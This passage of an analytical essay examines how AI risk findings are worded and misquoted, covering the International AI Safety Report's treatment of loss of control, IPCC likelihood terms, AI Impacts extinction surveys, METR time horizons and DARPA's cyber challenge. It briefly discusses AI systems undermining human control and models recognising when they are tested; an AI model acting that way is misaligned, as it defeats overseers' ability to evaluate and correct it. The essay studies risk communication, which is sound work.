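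Six sources against four doesn't show which view is more widely held, because people who consider a risk fanciful seldom write papers about it. The length of a list also doesn't show how good the publications are. Some could be experiments and others essays, and the numbers in brackets look the same for both.

The fourth sentence concludes that the risk has an "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The uncertain likelihood follows from the disagreement among experts, but the extreme severity depends mainly on those who consider extinction plausible. The paragraph began by stating that experts disagree about severity too, and only the word "potentially" reflects the other side's objection. A defender could fairly reply that severity means how bad an event would be if it happened, and that a small chance of an enormous harm deserves attention. "Uncertain likelihood" does allow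 for a probability close to zero, but it equally allows for 90%. An official therefore learns that the risk deserves attention, but not how much compared with, say, a pandemic.

### What survived from one edition to the next

The wording of this disagreement has changed in every version, as the table shows.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views in the section's key points | Implausible | Implausible | Implausible |
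| | Likely | Likely | Likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
| | "Low-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | "Modest-likelihood" but severe enough to warrant attention | |
| Period for the likelihood | None | "Next several years", in the executive summary and main text | None |
| Executive summary on future likelihood | Experts disagree about plausibility, timing and difficulty of mitigation | All three views | No mention of disagreement |
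| Executive summary on current systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | They lack the capabilities |

The description of the middle group's estimate of the risk changed from "low" to "modest" in eight months. Bengio did not give a number for either word, so readers can't tell whether these experts had become more worried or an editor had chosen a different word. In 2026 the middle group was merged with the people who thought loss of control likely. The two groups may well support some of the same precautions, such as better testing. But they would probably disagree about whether to stop developing the most advanced systems, and an official making that decision would want to know how many experts were in each group.

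In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues omit the disagreement about loss of control. They write that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas. This claim about current systems is firmer than before because it is no longer attributed to a consensus. They don't report how likely experts think a future loss of control is. They mention in the opening that some emerging risks are "more uncertain but could be severe", but don't name them. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the entry on jobs in the same summary gives both sides of the dispute among economists.

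The 2024 version was the most candid about the quality of the evidence. Bengio warned twice that scientists' opinions cannot replace research on loss of control, and explained that researchers had no agreed method for estimating its likelihood. In the same passage, he noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed the extinction statement, but that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control. The four-sentence paragraph in the 2026 version contains no such warning.

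### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

IPCC authors assess the strength of a finding before they assign it a probability. Under guidance adopted for the panel's fifth assessment, they grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also grade agreement across the scientific community, not just within the writing team, as low, medium or high.

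The authors then combine the two grades, without a set formula, into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence generally rises with both evidence and agreement. Authors may still be able to assign a level when evidence is limited but agreement is high. If agreement is also low, they may have too little information to do so, in which case they report only the two grades.

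If they can also estimate a probability, from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts, they may use the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give its likelihood. If their confidence is lower, they should state it alongside the likelihood.

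Fixed terms let readers see how a judgment changes from one report to the next. The IPCC's second assessment said that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. Its fourth, in 2007, called it "very likely", meaning a probability of 90% or more, that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. Readers can't make the same comparison between "low-likelihood" and "modest-likelihood", because those terms have no fixed meanings.

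The vocabulary also has drawbacks. *Uncertainty* (2022), a critical history of the IPCC's terms, faults them for pushing aside knowledge that is hard to grade, including Indigenous knowledge and much social science, while giving what remains a "veneer of completeness and authority". It also describes how the 2007 assessment left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its estimates of sea-level rise, while acknowledging the omission. A town that builds its levees for the middle of the projected range could suffer badly if the ice sheets break up quickly. Later guidance encouraged authors to describe such extremes.

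According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements to study how well language models judge confidence, final IPCC reports largely exclude findings of very low confidence. An AI assessment that strictly followed this practice might leave out loss of control because the evidence about it is thin, even though the consequences would be severe and it is the risk many readers most want to understand.

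A fixed vocabulary also gives opponents something to argue about. *Uncertainty* recounts how Saudi Arabia's delegation, at the session to approve the IPCC's 2021 summary, objected to the word "dominant" because it was not a calibrated term. The delegation repeatedly used the demand for quantification to slow the meeting. Germany's delegates, by contrast, argued that established facts needed no label of certainty.

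### How readers interpret the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people understand the scale as the IPCC intends. In an experiment published in 2009, they showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers often differed from the official meanings, even among volunteers who could consult the IPCC's definitions. Budescu's team published a much larger study in 2014, conducted in 24 countries and 17 languages. Again, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They took "very likely", officially 90% or more, to mean a lower probability, and "very unlikely", officially 10% or less, to mean a higher one. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

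This error would exaggerate the danger of a catastrophe that writers consider very unlikely and understate the danger of a harm they consider almost certain. An AI assessment that adopted the scale would therefore do well to print the numbers every time, not only in a table at the front.

Using separate scales for likelihood and confidence can also confuse readers. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of research on climate and finance, notes this risk when authors pair low confidence with a very high or very low likelihood. "Very likely (low confidence)" means that the authors' best estimate is at least 90% but that they don't much trust the basis for it. A hurried reader could easily think the two labels contradict each other.

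*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), which examines how language models communicate risk, describes a standard called linguistic calibration. A statement of confidence meets this standard if people who use it can make well-calibrated predictions, meaning that events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. "Some experts consider it implausible, others likely" would do badly by this standard, because readers who start out at 1% and readers who start out at 80% can each find their own view in it and keep their original estimate.

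### One AI claim in the IPCC's words

The conclusion that loss of control has "uncertain likelihood" would look very different in calibrated language. Here is one possible version, with a date and probability invented for illustration:

> It is very unlikely (0–10%) that, by the end of 2035, any general-purpose AI system will operate outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain (low confidence; limited evidence, low agreement).

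To publish this sentence, Bengio and colleagues would have to choose a date and a ceiling that critics could later hold against them, and settle on one definition of loss of control. Their executive summary requires "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the section itself requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A case where recovery was extremely costly but well understood would meet only the second definition. Experts who consider loss of control impossible could accept the sentence, since the range includes zero, but the writers would have to openly overrule those who think it likely within the period.

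If an AI safety finding had limited evidence and low agreement, the IPCC's rules would probably not allow a likelihood to be given. The finding might be reported with those two grades alone. Even that would be more informative than "experts disagree", because it separates a lack of evidence, which more experiments could reduce, from disagreement that might persist among people who have read all the same experiments.

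Their claim that current systems lack the necessary capabilities would be easier to convert. The writers could date it to December 2025, when they stopped collecting evidence, and mark it "high agreement". Grading the evidence would be harder, because much of it comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The writers would have to decide whether a reassuring result from such a model counts as robust evidence. They can avoid that decision in the executive summary because they state the claim there without qualification.

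### What forecasts and scenarios added

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the OECD and new numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

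Much of the value of a forecast like that is that results can count against it. A single 50% forecast allows for either outcome, but if models scored far above 55% on those problems well before 2027, that would suggest the forecasters had been too cautious. No score could show this if they had written only "experts expect progress to continue".

The edition also reports a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. In scenarios where AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters' estimates rose to 18%. This account makes clear what the event is, who answered and how far apart the groups are, but the medians don't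 show the spread within each group or which group has better reasons.

Such numbers can also show how much a verbal hedge leaves unspecified. In 2025 Bengio claimed that if AI progress is extremely rapid, it is "impossible to rule out" that AI will develop capabilities sufficient for loss of control within several years, and that this is unlikely if progress is not extremely rapid. Let *p* be the probability of extremely rapid progress, *a* the probability that the capabilities appear if it happens, and *b* the probability if it does not. The overall probability that they appear is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

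If the pilot study's event counts as extremely rapid progress, *p* is 0.2. "Unlikely" means at most 33% if it has the IPCC's meaning, and "impossible to rule out" allows *a* to be anything above zero. The overall probability could then be anywhere from almost zero to about 46% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.33). With the superforecasters' 8% for *p*, the upper limit falls only to about 38%. The vagueness of the two phrases therefore affects the answer more than raising *p* from 8% to 20% does. The range covers only the probability that the capabilities will exist, and AI systems would also have to use them to undermine control.

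The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each describes what AI systems can do, how they got there from 2025, and a historical parallel. The parallel for stalled progress is passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off around 1960 after three decades of rapid gains. For slower progress, it is the discovery of antibiotics, which became harder once researchers had found the easy ones. If progress continues, systems can complete many professional tasks on computers that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work.

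Officials can test their plans against these descriptions. A labour ministry could ask whether its retraining schemes would cope with each of the four scenarios, without first deciding which to expect. But the OECD calls all four plausible and gives no probabilities, so a reader may assume that each has a one-in-four chance. The historical parallels make the scenarios easier to remember, but they don't make any of them more likely.

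Neither addition covers the likelihood of loss of control. The institute's forecasts concern capabilities and the spread of AI, where researchers can write precise questions and check the answers within a few years. Bengio and colleagues still list the lack of "uncertainty estimation" as a gap for loss of control, which is the edition's most contested risk and one of its least quantified.

### False balance and false consensus

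False balance means giving a minority view the same standing as a majority one. A paragraph built on "some" and "others" always risks this, because it would read the same if nine experts in ten were on one side. Anyone who wants to delay action can then quote the disagreement. *Uncertainty* notes that opponents of climate policy regularly used scientists' careful statements of doubt to argue that governments should wait for complete knowledge. In AI, the two-camp format could exaggerate support for the worried experts if few take extinction seriously, or for the sceptics if most do.

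False consensus means presenting an open dispute as settled. The ice-sheet omission came close to this because the published range for sea-level rise looked more complete than it was. When a group is under pressure to agree on a single sentence, it tends to leave out whatever it can't agree on, which in AI safety often includes the most severe outcomes. A minority may also be right, especially in a young field where the evidence changes every few months.

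Whether to report agreement or dispute depends on the claim. In January 2025 Bengio could report that experts agreed current systems posed no meaningful risk of active loss of control, where a system itself undermines human control. Inventing an opposing camp for balance would have misled readers. The cited sources establish no majority view on how likely such loss of control is in future, so the 2026 edition rightly describes a dispute in its main text. Leaving the dispute out of the executive summary was the more serious fault, because many officials will read only the summary.

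Writers could reduce both dangers by indicating how large each camp is and what kind of evidence it relies on. The 2024 passage on economists did the first of these with the words "many", "some" and "fringe". For loss of control, even rough words like these would need support from a survey with a known sample and response rate. A survey would have its own errors, and a head count can't show which side has the better argument, but readers would at least know whether "some experts" meant a handful or half the field.

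## What did AI researchers say about extinction risk, and how was it misquoted?

The surveys by AI Impacts are the nearest thing to a head count of AI researchers' views on extinction. In the latest round with published results, from October 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

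A shorter and much better known claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It comes from the 2022 survey, but the people who popularized it left out who responded, how many responded and exactly what they were asked.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Newer polls of other groups can't replace those results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled an audience at Harvard using a slightly altered version of one AI Impacts question, and the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend and was not a sample of AI researchers. The larger University College London survey did not ask for probabilities.

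### Who received the surveys, and what they asked

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022, those venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 survey, the team randomly selected half of the previous year's authors, because another survey needed the other half, and contacted about 4,271 of them. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

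In 2023 the team invited every author it could reach from six venues and paid respondents $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. The response rate was 15%, but nearly four times as many people responded as in 2022. The 2016 survey was the smallest of the three, with 259 answers to the question of when machines would outperform people at every task, compared with 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023.

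All three surveys included a broad question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and estimate their "overall impact" on humanity in the long run by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

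In 2022 the team added two questions more directly about extinction, and it added a third in 2023. Each respondent received at most one of them, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another version gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 2023 question added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

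| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad" | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 655 | 5% | 41% |

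The median for an "extremely bad" impact was also 5% in 2016, but individual answers varied widely. In 2022 a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, while 48% put it at 10% or more. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 14%. A year later the mean was back to its 2016 level of 9%, and the share giving 10% or more had fallen to 38%. So on the only question that nearly everyone answered, it was no longer true that "half" of even the respondents gave 10% or more. The wider pool of venues probably doesn't explain the drop, since respondents from the two original conferences answered much as the others did.

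In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome was 23%, more than twice that of an extremely bad one.

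Extinction through failure to control AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the question about control had the higher median in both years, so anyone who quotes only that question is quoting the highest figure available. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, where a few answers can change it. AI Impacts also suggests that respondents may have found the more specific story easier to believe. In 2023, 51% of the 661 people asked about control gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the 1,321 asked about AI in general. The groups were random, and a gap of that size between them could still be chance.

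Grace and colleagues mostly describe the threshold as "at least" 10%, but in one passage they give the same percentages for people who estimated a "greater than 10%" chance. "At least" must be right for the control question, because the median was not above 10%, as it would have been if 51% had answered above 10%.

### From 162 answers to half the field

Two survey results from 2022 could each be described as "half". In one, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run impact. In the other, 81 of 162 respondents answered 10% or more to the question about control.

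Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, technology critics known from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, used the second in their 2023 talk "The A.I. Dilemma". According to The Singju Post's transcript, they said that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". They compared this to boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it think there is a 10% chance that everyone on board will die.

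Lester Holt, interviewing the same two men on television, cited the other result more carefully. In the transcript posted as *Video Link*, he refers to a survey in which "nearly half" of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". That is close to what AI Impacts had published, though it still omits the survey's low response rate.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a TIME article from April 2023, Tegmark (2023) wrote that "a recent survey showed" that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Later in the article, Tegmark repeated the claim without mentioning a survey, attributing the view to "half of all AI researchers". Both passages link to the AI Impacts page, which has the missing details. Tegmark compared the situation to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought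 had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

The table lists what changed on the way.

| | 2022 survey | Popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view | Half of the people who answered | Half of AI researchers, later "all" AI researchers |
| Which result | One of three questions on very bad outcomes, with medians of 5%, 5% and 10% | "The" survey result |
| What the number is | A median of 10% among 162 answers | A belief held by half the field |
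| What might happen | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Extinction |
| How many answered | 162 | "Over 700 top academics" |

The last row comes from an essay in The New York Times by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mathias Sundin of the website Warp News criticised it in May 2023 in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, pointing out that more than 700 people had replied to the survey but only 162 to this question. The larger number still circulates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, correctly attributes the 48% to "respondents" and keeps the phrase "extremely bad", but describes a survey of 738 conference attendees. AI Impacts had contacted authors, and 559 of them answered the question that produced the 48% figure.

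Replacing "respondents" with "researchers" was the most misleading change, because it hides the 83% who never replied. A median of 10% does mean that at least half of the people who answered gave 10% or more, so "half" is accurate if it refers only to them. Dropping "disempowerment" also matters, because AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. Some of them wrote in other catastrophes, and AI Impacts warns that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading simplification of its results.

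Sundin also objected to the plane analogy, arguing that nobody knew how to build the kind of AI in question, so asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of a jumbo jet. The plane analogy does give the 10% too much authority, because aircraft engineers would have test results and crash records behind their estimate, and the respondents had only their judgement. But Sundin's objection offers little comfort, since passengers would hardly feel safer if they learned that the engineers had never seen a finished aircraft.

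### The 2023 results in the press

Journalists oversimplified the next survey in a different way. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as if "the leading AI scientists" had agreed on it, which leaves out those who answered zero. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance". This understates their concern, because 58% had answered 5% or more, and many of them much more.

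Academic writers misquote the survey too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers "estimate a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The figure comes from 655 people's answers to a question about extinction or disempowerment, but the paper leaves out disempowerment. It does add that individual estimates range from practically zero to near certainty.

Misquotes can also understate researchers' concern. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a blog post about the University College London survey, has a headline as bold as Tegmark's sentence, but someone who named misinformation as their biggest worry may still have been worried about extinction.

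In September 2026, the extinction estimates in the news came from individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger, of Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It also gave estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Readers can tell whose opinions these are, but they can't combine them into a view of the field. They can't compare them directly either, because Axios gives no timeframe for Hinton's and Musk's estimates.

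### Was the response rate 4%?

Sundin's main charge was that the question behind the claim had a response rate of 4%, since 162 answers is 3.8% of 4,271 people. But a response rate is the share of people shown a question who answer it, and most of the 4,271 were never shown this one. To keep the survey short, the software showed it to only a random subset of respondents.

Grace and colleagues write that, in both surveys, over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. If that holds for the question about control, fewer than 180 people saw it.

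Using a small random subset of respondents makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error on 50% is about eight percentage points, so the share would probably have been between 42% and 58% if every respondent had answered. That uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about how people who never took the survey would have answered.

Sundin could have made more of another weakness, which is that only 536 of the 738 respondents in 2022 (73%) finished the survey. If all 202 who stopped early had answered below 10%, the share of respondents giving at least 10% would have been about 36% instead of 50%. There is no evidence that they all would have answered this way, but the 2022 data don't rule it out. In 2023, 95% finished, so this problem affects the newer results much less.

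### How much could the silent change?

Let *r* be the share of contacted people who responded, *p* the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, and *q* the share of non-respondents who would have done so. The share of all contacted people who would give at least 10% is then *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. In 2022, *r* was 0.173 and *p* was 0.5, but *q* is unknown.

If *q*, the share of nonrespondents who would put the risk at 10% or more, could be anything from 0 to 1, the share of everyone contacted who would do so lies between 8.6% and 91.4%. That range assumes that the 162 people who answered the question represent all 738 respondents. Without that assumption, we know only that 81 people gave at least 10% and 81 gave less, and the range widens to between 1.9% and 98.1%. The 2023 survey doesn't narrow it much. Its response rate was 15%, and 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the possible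 share of everyone contacted runs from about 6% to about 93%.

These are limits on what the survey alone can prove, and both extremes are implausible. For the true figure to be near 9%, almost none of the 3,533 people who didn't reply could have given a chance of 10% or more, although half of those who replied did. Even if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, the figure for everyone contacted in 2022 would fall to about 29%. Saying "half of AI researchers" means assuming that non-respondents think like respondents, and Harris and Tegmark never mentioned that assumption.

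In 2023, Grace and colleagues used public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to check whether the two groups differed. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as authors in general.

Most of these gaps seem to have had little effect on the answers. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. People from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%. A balanced sample might therefore have shown slightly more concern.

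But job titles and citation counts don't show whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this skewed the results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Just 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, so people already committed to worrying about AI can't have made up most of the sample. And among respondents who had given it little or very little thought, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

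The last answer is the most persuasive, and after it, it is hard to believe that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% median. It gives less support to the claim about 10%, which depends on how many respondents gave higher probabilities. The published figures on this are confusing. In one appendix table in Grace and colleagues, 34% of those who had thought little about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 71% of those who had thought a lot. The 71% figure is probably a mistake, because the next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more.

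The opposite problem is that some researchers read the questions and refuse to answer because they object to them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported in January 2024 that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part because many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

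The 2023 data put an upper bound on how much such walkouts could have changed the results. Another 492 people, about 15% of everyone who opened the survey, answered nothing. If all of them would have answered below 10%, the range of 38–51% would become roughly 32–43%. AI Impacts thinks the real effect is much smaller, since these people could see only the first three pages and only the third mentions extinction. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't responded. Of the 12 who used it, two disliked what they expected the research to lead to.

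None of this covers people who ignored the survey email, such as Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*. Mitchell told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". She also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace and colleagues' citation figures suggest that seniority didn't change the results much, but the team has no comparable answer to her criticism about the ethics conferences. Researchers at those conferences might well have ranked extinction lower.

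### Framing and funding

Dietterich objected that the wording made respondents assume machines able to outdo people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, so almost any answer could support an alarming headline. His objection applies to the question about long-run impact, which produced the 38% figure. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't contain that assumption, and they produced higher figures of 41%, 47% and 51%. Removing the assumption would therefore not obviously have made the results less alarming.

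Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is a fair description of all four questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. A vague question can establish whether they do, but a government can't use the answers to decide which danger to prepare for.

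The surveys themselves contain good evidence that wording affects answers. In 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the gap of about 70 years suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk that were lower by a factor of nearly a million after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning.

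Critics could argue that a respondent who writes "5%" might mean a tiny fraction of 1%. Grace thinks this unlikely, because someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally enter 0 or 1. This argument addresses rounding, but not the possibility that the respondent had no number in mind before being asked. Other surveys give some reason for caution. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues used similar wording and found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. In Karger's study, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

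Critics object that AI Impacts has taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that ranks extinction from AI among the world's most important problems. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the surveys that Grace and colleagues describe. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any one donor, and that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias.

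Donors' interests may well help to explain why a survey asks about extinction, but they are a poor explanation for the answers, since AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymised data and has hardly changed the broad question since 2016. Readers can therefore check for themselves whether the wording is loaded. Any summary of the result should include the response rate, because readers can't check how the 85% who didn't respond would have answered.

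An accurate summary would say that 15% of the authors contacted from six leading AI venues answered a survey in October 2023, and that between 38% and 51% of those respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

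## How do other figures change as they are repeated?

The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction reached the public without the survey's response rate. Other widely repeated claims about AI have lost other details, such as a success rate, the number of competitors or the word "nominated". The synthesis documents had left out some of those details before any journalist read them.

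### How fast are AI systems' tasks getting longer?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, produced the best-known measure of their progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they estimated a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes, and that of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, though they noted that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". They forecast that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, but only if the results carried over to real-world software work.

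In their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues reported the seven-month doubling for a stricter standard of 80% success. At that standard, the leading systems managed tasks of about 30 minutes, compared with more than two hours at 50%. The forecast was also more modest, with tasks lasting several days by 2030 instead of a month. The seven-month figure was still correct at the stricter standard, since METR's doubling time was 213 days at 80% success and 212 days at 50%, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

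That close match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR derives both horizons from a single curve fitted to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore *h* divided by the *b*-th root of 4. If *b* is similar for successive models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and has to double at the same rate.

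The 80% figure also depends on the choice of curve. METR (2026) reported in March that reasonable alternative curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If that holds for the systems Bengio and colleagues described, their half-hour figure could have been as high as an hour.

In the main text, Bengio and colleagues kept most of METR's cautions, including that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses and that the test tasks lack "messy" features of real work such as incomplete information. But they opened by claiming that agents can "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks, where "reliably" means 80% of the time. A technical supplement puts success at four-hour tasks below 25%, whereas METR's curve, with horizons of 2.5 hours at 50% and 20–30 minutes at 80%, gives about 40%. Raw results could fall below the curve,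 but the supplement doesn't explain the difference.

They dropped the qualification that progress might be accelerating, which made it look slower than it may have been. In January 2026, one of the METR paper's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper. Doubling every seven months would have produced growth of only about 2.4 times, while sixfold growth implies doubling every three and a half months. The author was cautious about the speed-up because METR had no human timings for most of its longer tasks and might have misjudged their length. Individual estimates are also very imprecise. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

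The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its July 2026 executive summary that "one study" had found the length of "certain software tasks" that AI systems can complete doubling every four to seven months. The four-month figure probably reflects the faster growth since 2024. The range is wide, because systems that start with half-hour tasks would reach tasks of about five and a half hours after two years at the slower rate and 32 hours at the faster one. The panel kept two useful hedges, "one study" and "certain", but its summary gives no success rate, so readers can't tell whether systems complete these tasks half the time or nearly always.

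Reuters dropped both hedges the same day. In The Express Tribune's version of the Reuters story, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), AI's "task complexity is doubling every four to seven months". The story replaced software tasks with AI tasks in general, and the panel's "human programmers" with "humans". The newspaper repeated the doubling claim in its subheading.

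"Complexity" is a poor substitute for length, because a long task can be simple but tedious. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, partly supports Reuters's wording. It finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, though with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. But that finding concerns 228 software engineering tasks. The January note reports that time horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, one model's horizon was about two minutes. A reader of the Reuters story would have no reason to expect such differences.

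### One AI agent or seven?

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, so the sentence seems to mean that one AI system can find about three-quarters of the weaknesses in the software people use.

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organisers added flaws to real open-source projects. The organisers made most of these flaws by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that the AI systems could not have seen them in training.

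The 77% is the combined result of all seven systems. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, reports that "competitors' systems discovered 54 unique synthetic vulnerabilities". Each vulnerability counted once, however many systems found it, and 54 is 77% of the 70 that DARPA first said its organisers had planted. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research supported one of the finalists, correctly said that the seven systems had found 77% "collectively".

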